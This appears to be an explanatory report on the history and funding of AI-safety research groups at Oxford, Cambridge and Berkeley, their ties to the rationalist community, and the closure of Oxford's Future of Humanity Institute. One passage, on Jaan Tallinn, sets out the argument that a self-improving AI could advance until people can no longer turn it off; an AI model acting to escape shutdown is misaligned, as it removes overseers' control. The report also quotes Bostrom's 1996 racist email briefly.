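# University AI-safety research groups with roots in the rationalist community, and who paid for them

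## The rationalist community and its links to universities

Since 2005 several universities have housed small groups that study existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. These groups focus mainly on the risk from advanced artificial intelligence. The best known are the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. All three have had links to the rationalist community, which formed around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong to study reasoning and, often, risks from AI. The links vary considerably. FHI helped start the blog from which the community grew, while a computer-science professor launched CHAI with help from a researcher on leave from the community's oldest non-profit.

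### The institute, the blogs and the workshops

That non-profit is older than the community itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology published by Timelines, gives the day as 27 July. The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013. Its offices are in Berkeley, but it is not part of any university.

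MIRI says its founders wanted to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to think that aligning such a system with humane values would be a problem in its own right, and the institute turned most of its research to that. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, describes the original mission more mildly, as helping humanity "prepare for the moment when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence". MIRI's version is probably the more accurate account of its aims in 2000, because an organisation that now wants AI development to stop has little to gain from admitting that it set out to hasten it.

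Yudkowsky's interest in teaching rationality grew out of frustration, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, a page from the community's own wiki. During his years on a mailing list called SL4, he kept finding that his correspondents could not reason in ways he thought obvious. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. He returned to AI research, made less progress than he wanted, and decided to teach reasoning skills first so that there would be people able to do the AI work. The community's account of itself may be too neat, but MIRI's history agrees with it and lists his essays on rationality among his efforts at field-building, the deliberate work of creating a research field by funding people, events, training and institutions.

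Most of those essays first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that opened in November 2006; Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first post to about the 20th. The blog had a few dozen authors, according to Overcoming Bias' *About* page, but Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wrote most of the posts. Early in 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new sister site, LessWrong, and Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as his own blog.

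Accounts of when LessWrong opened differ by a few weeks. The site's wiki gives February 2009, while the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists, gives early March. The post archive at GreaterWrong supports the February date, as it includes Yudkowsky's post "About Less Wrong", dated 23 February.

Yudkowsky's near-daily essays, known as The Sequences, gave the new site, LessWrong, its first content and much of its readership. Activity peaked between 2011 and 2013. Many of the core members then stopped posting. Some put their time into the growing rationalist community in the San Francisco Bay Area, others left to write their own blogs, and MIRI had enough supporters by then for Yudkowsky to return to AI research. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), usually said to have started in 2012, taught rationality at in-person workshops. By 2016 some users were calling LessWrong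 dead. A team under Oliver Habryka rebuilt it in 2017 with its first full-time developers, and activity recovered, according to LessWrong's short history of the site.

Within about a dozen years the community had a research institute, a forum and a training charity, but none of them could award doctorates or appoint professors.

### Effective altruism, a neighbour with a different origin

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. It is distinct from the rationalist community, but outsiders often, and understandably, confuse the two. Many people belong to both, and effective altruists picked up habits from Yudkowsky's essays, such as stating how confident they are in a belief as a probability and comparing options by expected value (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities).

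The rationalists started with errors in thinking, while effective altruism grew out of moral philosophy and economics. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the final report on FHI, Anders Sandberg (2024), a long-serving researcher there, credits Toby Ord and William MacAskill with bringing these ideas together in Oxford. He singles out an early paper by Ord whose argument did not concern AI. It compared health programmes in poor countries and showed that their cost-effectiveness varied by many orders of magnitude, so a donor who failed to prioritise could easily lose 99% of the good the money might have done.

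Effective altruism took up AI later, partly through Oxford. According to Sandberg, effective altruists adopted FHI's concern with existential risk, while FHI's researchers adopted effective altruism's practice of choosing topics by counterfactual impact, the difference their work would make compared with what would have happened anyway. The movement once concentrated on malaria nets and deworming. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, it now steers tens of billions in grants and counts existential risk from AI among its top concerns. It accounts for a small part of the work on global health or animal welfare but dominates AI safety, in part because it arrived so early. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so the outlet has a close view of this circle and no obvious motive to exaggerate how much of the field depends on it.

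Open Philanthropy, which has its roots in effective altruism, became FHI's most important funder in FHI's later years. Its grants are evidence of who paid for the research, but not that the people it paid were rationalists.

### What a university group needs

Unlike a non-profit such as MIRI, which can hire whom it likes, a group inside a university works under other people's rules. It needs a host, a principal investigator, positions and money.

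The host is the department, faculty or school that gives the group an address, administers its accounts and is responsible for its appointments. FHI's host was Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and for years FHI shared offices with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. A host's discipline limits whom the group can hire. Sandberg reports that FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior candidates from outside philosophy, which was awkward for an institute that set out to combine philosophy with computer science, mathematics and economics.

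A principal investigator is the academic formally responsible for a research grant and the staff it funds. This is normally somebody who already holds a university appointment, which is one reason why donors who want to open a centre have to find a professor who also wants one.

Academics from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels, so some recruits had to promise work that those academics would recognise as scholarship. Because dismissing anyone was close to impossible, the institute offered contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg guesses that about 30% of hires got an extension. He counts the short contracts among the institute's strengths because they let it take a chance on unusual candidates, but they also meant that most of the staff would soon need a job elsewhere.

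Funders give money as grants or gifts. A grant typically pays for a stated project over a stated period. A gift can leave the recipient freer, especially if it is unrestricted, meaning that the recipient may spend it on any part of its work. FHI's first major project ran on a European Union grant for research on human enhancement. The staff produced the required "deliverables" and tried to protect some time for the questions they cared about. According to a LessWrong comment from the institute's side, which Sandberg quotes, FHI had too little unrestricted money and so had to seek academic funds, which obliged it to do less relevant work. Private donors might then look at that work and decide not to give.

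Academic funders prefer topics with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a clear disciplinary home. According to Sandberg, FHI began with none of these. People who already worried about existential risk did not need convincing on any of those points, so the rationalist community could offer universities money, staff and administrative help for a subject that the usual funders avoided.

### Five kinds of tie

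This report counts a person as tied to the rationalist community if there is a record of them holding a position at MIRI or CFAR, writing on LessWrong over a sustained period, or describing such a tie themselves. People with these ties have been connected to university groups in five different ways.

- Founder. Someone from the community sets up the group. None of the three large centres is a clean case. FHI comes nearest, because its founder, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, also helped to launch Overcoming Bias, but he founded the institute a year before the blog existed.
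- Donor. Someone from the community pays. At Cambridge a donor joined two senior professors to start CSER.
- Research staff. Someone from the community does research in a group that another person heads. Andrew Critch took leave from MIRI to help launch CHAI and became its first research scientist in March 2018, as Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* records. MIRI's newsletter announced at the time that he would go on working with its team, so the tie outlasted the change of employer.
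- Administrator. Someone from the community takes on the hiring, accounts and events that would otherwise fall to academics. Critch's leave from MIRI also went into launching the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that pays for services and staff on behalf of university groups.
- Former member who later became a professor. Such a person can be the principal investigator, so the group no longer depends on finding a sympathetic outsider with a chair.

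Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was FHI's administrator when CSER began at Cambridge in 2012, and he became CSER's founding executive director. Sandberg calls him instrumental in making the new centre a reality. His earlier post at FHI, a university institute, does not by itself make him a rationalist.

This report calls someone a member or former member of the rationalist community only if they have said so in a published statement or held a documented post in one of the community's organisations. Critch qualifies through his post at MIRI. Other ties show only contact, so receiving a grant from any funder or speaking at the same conference is not enough.

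David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, posts on LessWrong. In 2023 he used the forum to list the reasons that AI-safety researchers outside academia had given him for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues. According to Transformer, he also warned the forum's readers that some of the claims made there lead established academics to think them ignorant and overconfident. His posts link him to the rationalist community but don't establish that he was ever a member. Only he could say whether he was one or was a critic who went where the readers were.

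The rule will miss some people, such as someone who has read LessWrong every day for ten years and agrees with most of it but has never said so in print. Guessing from friends and funders would be worse, because it would include nearly everyone. Transformer describes a field in which a close-knit group of donors pays for much of the training and Bay Area researchers often share offices, houses and partners.

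### The main groups

| Group | University | Years and present status | Head | Kind of tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford | 2005 to 2024; closed on 16 April 2024 | Nick Bostrom, professor and founder | Founder helped to launch Overcoming Bias, which began as outreach by the institute |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Cambridge | From 2012; no closure on record | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, founding executive director, alongside two senior professors | Donor |
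| Center for Human-Compatible AI | University of California, Berkeley | From 2016; no closure on record | Stuart Russell, professor and founder | Research staff and administration, through Andrew Critch of MIRI |
| Smaller groups under one professor, such as David Krueger's | Montreal, in Krueger's case | Krueger in post in 2025 | David Krueger, professor | Writing on LessWrong |

Professors from outside the community headed most of the large centres. Russell was an established computer scientist when he founded CHAI, and Transformer counts him and Bostrom among the handful of academics who brought AI safety from MIRI's circle to mainstream researchers. Members of the community took part as donors and staff.

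Bostrom is hard to classify. He cannot have come out of LessWrong, which opened four years after his institute, and he had an academic career of his own. But he was there when Overcoming Bias began, so he was outside the rationalist community only in the sense that he preceded it.

### From Oxford to LessWrong

At Oxford, some of the influence ran from the university to the community. Sandberg lists Overcoming Bias among FHI's early outreach and calls it a seed for LessWrong. He was writing eighteen years later and with evident affection, but a personal blog entry from the time also describes the new blog as part of the Oxford institute. *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), posted on 23 November, within days of the launch, names Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the people behind it.

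It is less certain how much "part of" meant. Timelines credits Hanson with starting the blog. He taught in Virginia but was also an FHI research associate, so both accounts can be right. Overcoming Bias stated that none of the organisations it listed as supporters had paid anyone to blog or necessarily endorsed the views there. Most likely, Oxford lent the blog its name and some of its people, and whoever wanted to write for it did, which soon meant mostly Hanson and Yudkowsky.

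Oxford's help was valuable to Yudkowsky, although he already had a non-profit and a mailing list and might well have gathered a following without it. He wrote on Overcoming Bias alongside academics for two years, and when he left, his posts there became the starting material for LessWrong.

Contact continued after the blogs separated. Yudkowsky had spoken at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, and he and Bostrom co-wrote a handbook chapter on the ethics of artificial intelligence. In December 2012, people from FHI and MIRI met over breakfast after a conference in Oxford to discuss future plans. Carl Shulman and Katja Grace joined Overcoming Bias as bloggers that year. Shulman later wrote papers with Bostrom on embryo selection, races between AI developers and the moral status of digital minds. Grace led a 2017 survey of AI experts, which Sandberg includes in his account of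 FHI's work on AI governance.

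## An institute inside a philosophy faculty: Oxford, 2005 to 2024

Nick Bostrom found the money for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) before the rationalist community existed. His donor was James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and author of more than a hundred books, who thought the twenty-first century would make or break humanity. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford over £70m, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of it reached FHI through the James Martin 21st Century School, now the Oxford Martin School, which funds interdisciplinary research.

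### Martin's gift and the first staff

Bostrom was then a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty of Philosophy. In *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), the journalist Tom Ough writes that Bostrom heard of Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, and made his case to the university's development office, which deals with donors. FHI's staff told a different story, in which Bostrom sat next to Martin at a donors' dinner and won him over. Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point, and Martin, who died in 2013, can no longer be asked. Either way, Bostrom got his own institute largely because he already worked at the university when a donor with similar interests came along.

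The first grant was enough to fund a few people for three years. The grant and its later extensions totaled £1.3m between 2006 and 2012, less than 2% of what Martin gave Oxford.

Apart from Bostrom, FHI had three salaried researchers in these years. One was Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist who was interviewed in July 2005 and impressed the panel partly because he could design websites. The other two were probably among Toby Ord, Rebecca Roache and Rafaela Hillerbrand, who appear in photographs in Sandberg's final report taken at FHI or its events in 2007 and 2008.

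Sandberg, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had all belonged to the Extropians, a 1990s mailing list for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to radically improve human bodies and lifespans. Yudkowsky often corresponded with Bostrom. The list was therefore FHI's oldest link with the future rationalists. In a personal post, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg writes that 1990s transhumanism "begat rationalism that begat effective altruism", and that the later movements drew in many people who would otherwise have become transhumanists.

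Martin's money did not cover all of FHI's work. From 2006 to 2008, FHI also worked on ENHANCE, a project for the European Union. It shared the Oxford part with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, and they studied cognitive enhancement, meaning ways to improve people's mental abilities. The University of Oxford Philosophy Faculty's staff page *Anders Sandberg* lists him as working on ENHANCE at the Uehiro Centre in 2006 and 2007, and as an FHI fellow only from 2007. Sandberg dates his time at FHI from January 2006. Most likely he worked with Bostrom from the start, while the Uehiro Centre's European grant paid for his post.

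Between November 2005 and July 2007, the small staff produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and 5 books. Sandberg concedes that they may have done a fair amount of this to satisfy grants. By 2010 they had concluded that enhancement would matter less in the coming years than catastrophic risks and artificial intelligence, and they let most of their enhancement work wind down.

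### New hires and an insurance company

Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*. While he was writing it, FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical AI safety researchers. MIRI had already worked on the same problem for years, but this shared subject does not show that either man came from the rationalist community, and Sandberg introduces them only by the jobs they took.

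The ties of other people around FHI, including the Overcoming Bias bloggers Katja Grace and Carl Shulman, are easier to document. Ord is tied to effective altruism as a co-founder of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge 10% of their earnings to charities they consider effective. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, was another Extropian. The senior researchers who gave FHI its character have documented ties more to transhumanism and effective altruism than to LessWrong. A commenter under Sandberg's report on the EA Forum quotes a claim from Bostrom's website that FHI helped to incubate the rationalist community.

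Funders in this period still gave money for particular subjects. In 2011 the Martin School agreed to a second large grant, for a programme on the effects of future technology. As part of that programme, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how easily computers could take over particular jobs, and produced the widely quoted figure that 47% of jobs may be at risk.

Amlin, a reinsurance company, brought FHI a problem from its own industry. Insurers rely on the same few mathematical models of catastrophes, so if one is wrong, many companies could make the same mistake at once, much as banks did before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. By 2015 FHI's researchers had devised a score for this kind of systemic risk. Amlin paid £0.9m for the work, close to what the Martin School had paid for the whole technology programme. Sandberg believes the project was the first collaboration with industry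 in the history of Oxford philosophy. He also says it was "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed the work to another Oxford institute.

### What the early budget adds up to

Sandberg gives the early budget in a footnote and the larger grants in his main text. The table combines them and keeps his rounding for the 2017 and 2018 figures.

| Funder | Years | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006 to 2012 | £1.3m | Starting and running FHI |
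| Martin School, Future of Technology programme | 2012 to 2014 | £1.2m | Long-range technological change |
| Amlin | 2013 to 2016 | £0.9m | Systemic risk in insurance |
| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £760,000 | Donations |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8m | Grants to FHI's researchers |
| European Research Council | By 2017 | €2m | Decisions under radical uncertainty |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6m | Reserves and new junior staff |
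| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | Up to £13.3m | AI, biosecurity, long-term strategy, training |

Sandberg states that from 2005 to 2016, 60% of the funding came from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. The first four rows roughly match this split, with 60% of their £4.16m total coming from the Martin School, 22% from Amlin and 18% from private individuals. A private donor also gave £225,000 to the technology programme, and it is unclear from the footnote whether the £760,000 from private individuals includes it. If it does not, the shares become 57%, 21% and 22%, which still match his figures when rounded to the nearest 10%.

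However, this split cannot cover all of FHI's income. The three shares add up to 100%, which leaves no room for academic grants, but FHI had ENHANCE at the beginning and the Future of Life and European Research Council awards towards the end. The total of £4.16m over eleven years is also only about £380,000 a year. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy's page *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) put FHI's income at around £1m a year, most of it from academic grants, which were irregular and hard to predict.

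Sandberg's percentages may have innocent explanations. The Uehiro Centre may have held the ENHANCE money, and FHI may have spent most of the later awards after 2016. He may also have counted only the money that kept the institute itself running. But a reader who sees only his percentages will underestimate how much FHI depended on ordinary academic funding, which its staff complained about having to chase.

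*Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, an article in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, reports that Elon Musk gave £1m in 2015 for AI research. The year, subject and rough size match the Future of Life award already in the table, so adding this sum would probably count the same money twice.

### Open Philanthropy and the money that needed hires

*Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and made it much easier for FHI to raise money. The European Research Council paid €2m for a project on how to improve on the precautionary principle when nobody knows the odds. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant of £1,620,452 was more flexible. FHI planned to put £1m of it into unrestricted reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327m, a little over a year's spending.

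The reserves mattered because FHI relied on uncertain grants to pay its staff. With a year's money in hand, it could offer someone a job before knowing whether a grant application had succeeded, and keep paying a researcher between grants.

Open Philanthropy published its doubts about FHI. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, admired Bostrom's work and thought *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of AI risk to date. But junior researchers seemed to him to get little attention from anyone acting as a principal investigator, and much of FHI's most valuable work was Bostrom's own. Other funders already paid for that work, so additional funding might achieve less. He also thought FHI's technical knowledge of machine learning and biotechnology was somewhat limited. FHI's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's page about the grant before it went online, so they knew about these reservations.

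Sixteen months later, Open Philanthropy offered about eight times as much, up to £13,428,434 over three years (Open Philanthropy grant page, *Future of Humanity Institute*). That could have meant nearly £4.5m a year for an institute that had recently operated on £1m a year. It was the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. According to the university's announcement, Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), the donors had committed £6m at the outset and earmarked further funds for recruiting staff.

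Much of the money was for people early in their careers. The Research Scholars Programme, under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, gave young researchers two years at FHI without confining them to a narrow project. Up to eight graduate students would get full scholarships. The award also supported biosecurity researchers and the Governance of AI Program, which Allan Dafoe had started at FHI in 2017 to study how governments and companies should handle advanced AI. Open Philanthropy later added two grants totalling £1,298,023 for more research scholars. It also gave $939,263 for doctoral places.

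Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors. It put desks wherever they fit, and people stood through research meetings because the rooms were full.

Even so, FHI left a large part of the 2018 award unspent. Sandberg says this was because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later froze hiring altogether. The terms of the award made both problems worse, because money beyond the £6m came only if FHI recruited, and the faculty had to approve and administer the appointments.

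By January 2021, when Open Philanthropy last updated the figure, it had committed $12,250,810, roughly £9m to £10m at the exchange rates of those years. The rest of the award still depended on hiring. There is no record of how much of the committed money FHI left unspent. An anonymous commenter under Sandberg's report estimated that FHI had at least £10m in the bank in 2020, but the passage he quoted in support doesn't give that figure, and some of the award had only been promised by then.

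### Two accounts of the same quarrel

The best-known evidence against the faculty is that an administrator had to read and write 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account inside the Faculty of Philosophy, after both the funder and the university had approved it. The administrator proposed a joke unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails. Carrick Flynn, who had a Yale law degree and had first volunteered at FHI for basic office tasks, confirmed in a comment under Sandberg's report that the emails were his. The story is therefore first-hand, but it concerns one grant and does not show who caused the delay.

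The pandemic supplied a more serious example. Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, an article for the magazine Asterisk, describes a forecasting project that Jan Kulveit led at FHI during the first wave of COVID-19. Kulveit wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world and had an offer of philanthropic money. Part of the money would have gone on outside software engineers, and accepting it through the university proved too difficult. The extension never happened. (Asterisk receives money from Open Philanthropy, and Ough discloses this.)

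Bostrom blamed a difference in culture. He told Ough that the faculty would hire someone to teach ancient philosophy and forty years later replace that person with someone else to teach ancient philosophy, whereas FHI wanted to change direction quickly and hire to match. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, thought the faculty wanted peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals that other scholars would cite, while FHI wanted "cool ideas that could improve the world".

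The faculty's complaints were more mundane. FHI's staff used Gmail instead of the required Outlook and travelled without risk assessments. Once they bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. Each lapse was trivial, but the faculty's office had to fix them for a group that had outgrown the faculty in income and publicity and whose staff were mostly not philosophers.

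Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's former administrator, puts more of the blame on FHI than its other veterans do. Ough quotes him as writing that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In the discussion under Sandberg's report, another reader asked whether "garden variety incompetence" at Oxford might explain the closure. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that he expected the biggest single cause was Bostrom's incompetence in managing the relationship with the faculty. He also objected that FHI praised its administrators for working absurd hours instead of fixing the problems that made those hours necessary, which he thought it still could have done in his time.

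Flynn, who did the same kind of work, wrote in the same discussion that "FHI died because Oxford killed it." Both men may be right about what they saw. Ó hÉigeartaigh's account covers about four years, in which he believes he half-repaired relations with the faculty and the Martin School, and he concedes that the damage may have been beyond repair by the time of the freeze. His testimony carries more weight because it goes against the version his former colleagues prefer.

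Sandberg, whose sympathies are entirely with FHI, also gives it support. He complains of "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" but admits that FHI did not put enough effort into university politics to keep a stable relationship with its host. He writes that its staff made serious missteps several times because they misjudged how other parts of the university would take a message. He thinks they also "somewhat failed" to replace the informal habits of a small group with a structure fit for a large one. *Thoughts at the End of an Era* compares Oxford to a coral reef full of holes where odd fish can live. In this comparison, FHI grew too big for its hole and could either stay exposed or enlarge the hole and upset its neighbours.

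FHI asked Open Philanthropy, by then its biggest donor, to tell Oxford's vice-chancellor that the institute should have more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was poorly received. The reaction is understandable, since a university that lets one funder press for changes in how it governs a department invites other funders to do the same.

### The freeze

In 2020 the faculty froze hiring and fundraising at FHI. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed the aim was to stifle the institute. Several said relations had worsened after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. The chair declined an interview. The university answered Ough's detailed questions with the short statement it had already issued on the closure, which does not mention the freeze. The only view of the motive on record is therefore the staff's, and they were not neutral.

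Ough reports that the faculty sometimes negotiated exceptions to the ban on hiring. Open Philanthropy lists a 2021 grant of $3,121,861 over two years, paid through the university, for FHI's early-career programme. Either the faculty allowed this grant too, or the parties had agreed on it before the freeze.

FHI's largest team, Dafoe's Governance of AI Program, left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it left to escape restrictions that the faculty's administration had imposed. The team continued its work and, from its point of view, the move was a success, but FHI could not hire replacements at the time.

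Cotton-Barratt resigned in August of that year. In a letter to Bostrom, which he also sent to staff and some allies, he praised Bostrom as an intellectual leader but criticised him as a manager. According to Ough, who has read it, Cotton-Barratt wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, put little effort into communicating with staff, and gave his own research priority over FHI's relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty through someone other than Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom called it well-meant but "a bit of a facepalm" and thought it had set FHI back by about a year in its dealings with the administration. In effect, it confirmed what the faculty already suspected, as Beckstead had publicly raised a milder version of the same worry four years earlier.

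FHI's short contracts caused most of the remaining damage, because such contracts work only while new people keep arriving. Under a hiring freeze, almost everyone on a first contract in late 2020 would reach the end of it by late 2023, and even in normal times FHI extended only a minority of these contracts. The faculty could therefore shrink FHI just by waiting, without dismissing anyone. Sandberg admits in *Thoughts at the End of an Era* that the contracts "really bit us once we could not hire".

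He still defends them as a filter for people who cared more about the work than about a career. In the discussion under Sandberg's report, the philosopher Richard Chappell pointed out that they also filter out mid-career academics with families, who will not give up a permanent post for a two-year job and who might have brought FHI a great deal. Such senior academics might also have known how to get on with a faculty.

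The administrators bore much of the strain. Tanya Singh, who held several senior posts in operations, sometimes worked 22 hours in a day. Flynn confirms the figure and says no one should work such hours. When she left in June 2022, FHI had shrunk to the size it had been when she arrived in 2017. The faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of Singh's hours. By then FHI could also no longer update its own website.

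Looking for a way out, FHI's senior staff considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, leaving the university altogether, and appointing a chief executive so that Bostrom could direct only the research. They also discussed moving to the Faculty of Physics, and some suspected the philosophers of sabotaging that move, though Ough offers no proof. Leaving had worked for Dafoe's team, but many of those who remained did not want to give up the Oxford name. Bostrom later said he wished he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020.

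### Bostrom's email and the decision to close

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that Émile Torres, a critic and former supporter of his ideas, had found an email Bostrom sent to the Extropians' list in 1996, when he was 23. In it he wrote that black people were "more stupid" than white people, said he thought this was true, and used a racial slur to show how most readers would take such a sentence. Bostrom published the email himself, with an apology repudiating it. Some FHI staff found the apology insensitive.

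The university suspended him while it investigated. In August a representative wrote to him that the university did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he returned to work. Late that year the faculty announced it would not renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff.

These events were only a few months apart, and people suspected a connection. Cherwell described the email in its report on the closure but gave no evidence that it had led to the closure. The dates mostly count against a connection, because when the email became public, the freeze was already more than two years old, the governance team had gone and the staff had shrunk. One commenter in an EA Forum discussion, *FHI has shut down yesterday*, had advised on a review of FHI's place in Oxford before the controversy and said its relations with the university were already "highly dysfunctional" at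 the time. Bostrom says he asked the university whether the email had played any part and was told it had not. Ough notes that Oxford has not contradicted his account.

The affair may still have done indirect harm. While suspended, Bostrom could not contact his colleagues or work for FHI. His staff wanted to know the university's plans, but it refused to discuss them with staff because such matters were for the director. So for more than half a year near its end, FHI had nobody who could negotiate for it.

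Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), heard about the closure in March 2024 from an IT worker who told him he would have to hand back his computer. FHI shut on 16 April. In its farewell statement, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of operational capacity to manage the institute. That reason is consistent with the trouble over hiring, and both sides could accept it without agreeing on who was at fault.

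Oxford's public explanation was vaguer. It told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided, after doing so, to close FHI. It acknowledged FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field" and expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. A spokesperson told Cherwell that the decision was difficult and thanked the researchers.

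Ough observed that the Global Priorities Institute, which also worked on very large questions within the Faculty of Philosophy, had survived. He thought it less eccentric than FHI and easier for other academics to recognise as scholarship, which suggests that the faculty objected to FHI's behaviour rather than its subject. The institute has since closed too, according to someone replying to the forum user barkbellowroar in *barkbellowroar's quick takes*. The reply gives no reason for the closure, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it once seemed.

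## A donor and two senior professors: Cambridge from 2012

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge had two senior academics among its three founders, whereas Nick Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow when he started his institute at Oxford. Huw Price held the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy, and Martin Rees, a cosmologist, was Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society. The third founder, Jaan Tallinn, was an Estonian programmer who had helped to build Skype. He provided the first funding and introduced the concern about AI, which he had picked up from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays.

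### How Tallinn found the essays

Tallinn came across Yudkowsky's writing in 2007 or 2008, while he was still at Skype and looking for something to do next. He told the story on the podcast Manifold in April 2026. The essays were then on Overcoming Bias, mixed in with Robin Hanson's posts and long comment threads, so Tallinn wrote a program to extract them. It put them in chronological order, labelled the links so that he knew which were worth following, and cut off each comment thread where Yudkowsky stopped replying. Even so, Yudkowsky could write faster than Tallinn could read. Tallinn emailed him unprompted, and they met in 2009. After that, Tallinn was convinced that he had to do something about AI.

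The argument about recursive self-improvement persuaded Tallinn. If an AI system becomes good enough at designing AI, it can improve itself, and the improved version can make further improvements, until people can no longer turn it off. The mathematician I. J. Good had published the idea in 1965, but Tallinn first read it in Yudkowsky's posts, as he explained at EA Global (2018), an effective altruism conference. He said he looked for bugs in such arguments, as he would in code, and if he found none, he gave the argument some probability of being right.

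By May 2011 Tallinn was defending the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, to a sceptic, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky complained that he saw few technical credentials or accomplishments among the institute's staff. In the transcript they edited together (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Tallinn replied that he had programmed computers for most of his life and could vouch that these people were very intelligent and understood the problem. He added that the world needed many more research groups of this kind, and that he knew of between two and five.

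Karnofsky's complaint was about credentials, which a university, unlike a rich programmer, can supply. Tallinn met Price within months of that call, although he had not proposed a university centre during it.

By his own account, he was tied to the rationalist community first as a reader and later as a donor. On Manifold he also called himself a supporter of Oliver Habryka's group, which revived LessWrong. None of this makes him a member by this report's rule, and "donor" adequately describes his role at Cambridge.

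### A taxi in Copenhagen and a lecture in Cambridge

In the summer of 2011 Tallinn and Price shared a taxi to a conference dinner in Copenhagen, and Price asked what Tallinn was working on. *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013), Price's essay for the New York Times, recalls that Tallinn thought himself as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Price already knew the argument about an "intelligence explosion", but he had never met anyone who found it so pressing, least of all a practical person in the software business.

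Tallinn used his reputation deliberately. He told EA Global that his career had given him a "brand" he could attach to arguments he believed but other people would otherwise ignore, and he gave Price as his example. If he was right, Price had heard much the same argument before and took it seriously this time because Tallinn was making it.

Price wrote that he had not yet seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn. But he thought machines might well come to match or exceed human intelligence, and he saw no compelling reason to be confident that humans would survive the change in reasonable shape.

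Price was about to move from Sydney to his new chair in Cambridge, where he already knew Rees. Rees had written about catastrophic risks in *Our Final Century* (2003), although his work focused mainly on biotechnology. Price saw himself as "a kind of catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn and their circles. According to Hebden's *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (2015), Price and Rees arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture so that all three could meet, and they agreed at that meeting to set up a centre.

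The occasion was probably Tallinn's lecture of 1 February 2012 for the university's Centre for Science and Policy, which Loveless (2012) summarised in *The Intelligence Stairway*. Tallinn described a staircase in which each step is an agent that controls the Earth's future and creates its own replacement. Humans were the third step, and machines would be a later one. He thought general AI would most likely appear by accident, from a bug in a program, and he wanted policies to prevent such accidents.

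Hebden writes that under Rees's influence, the centre soon took on synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering as well as AI. Tallinn told EA Global that he was fascinated by how cleverly Rees, whom he described as a politician, balanced the "craziness" of the message against how it would come across.

### A centre without rooms or researchers

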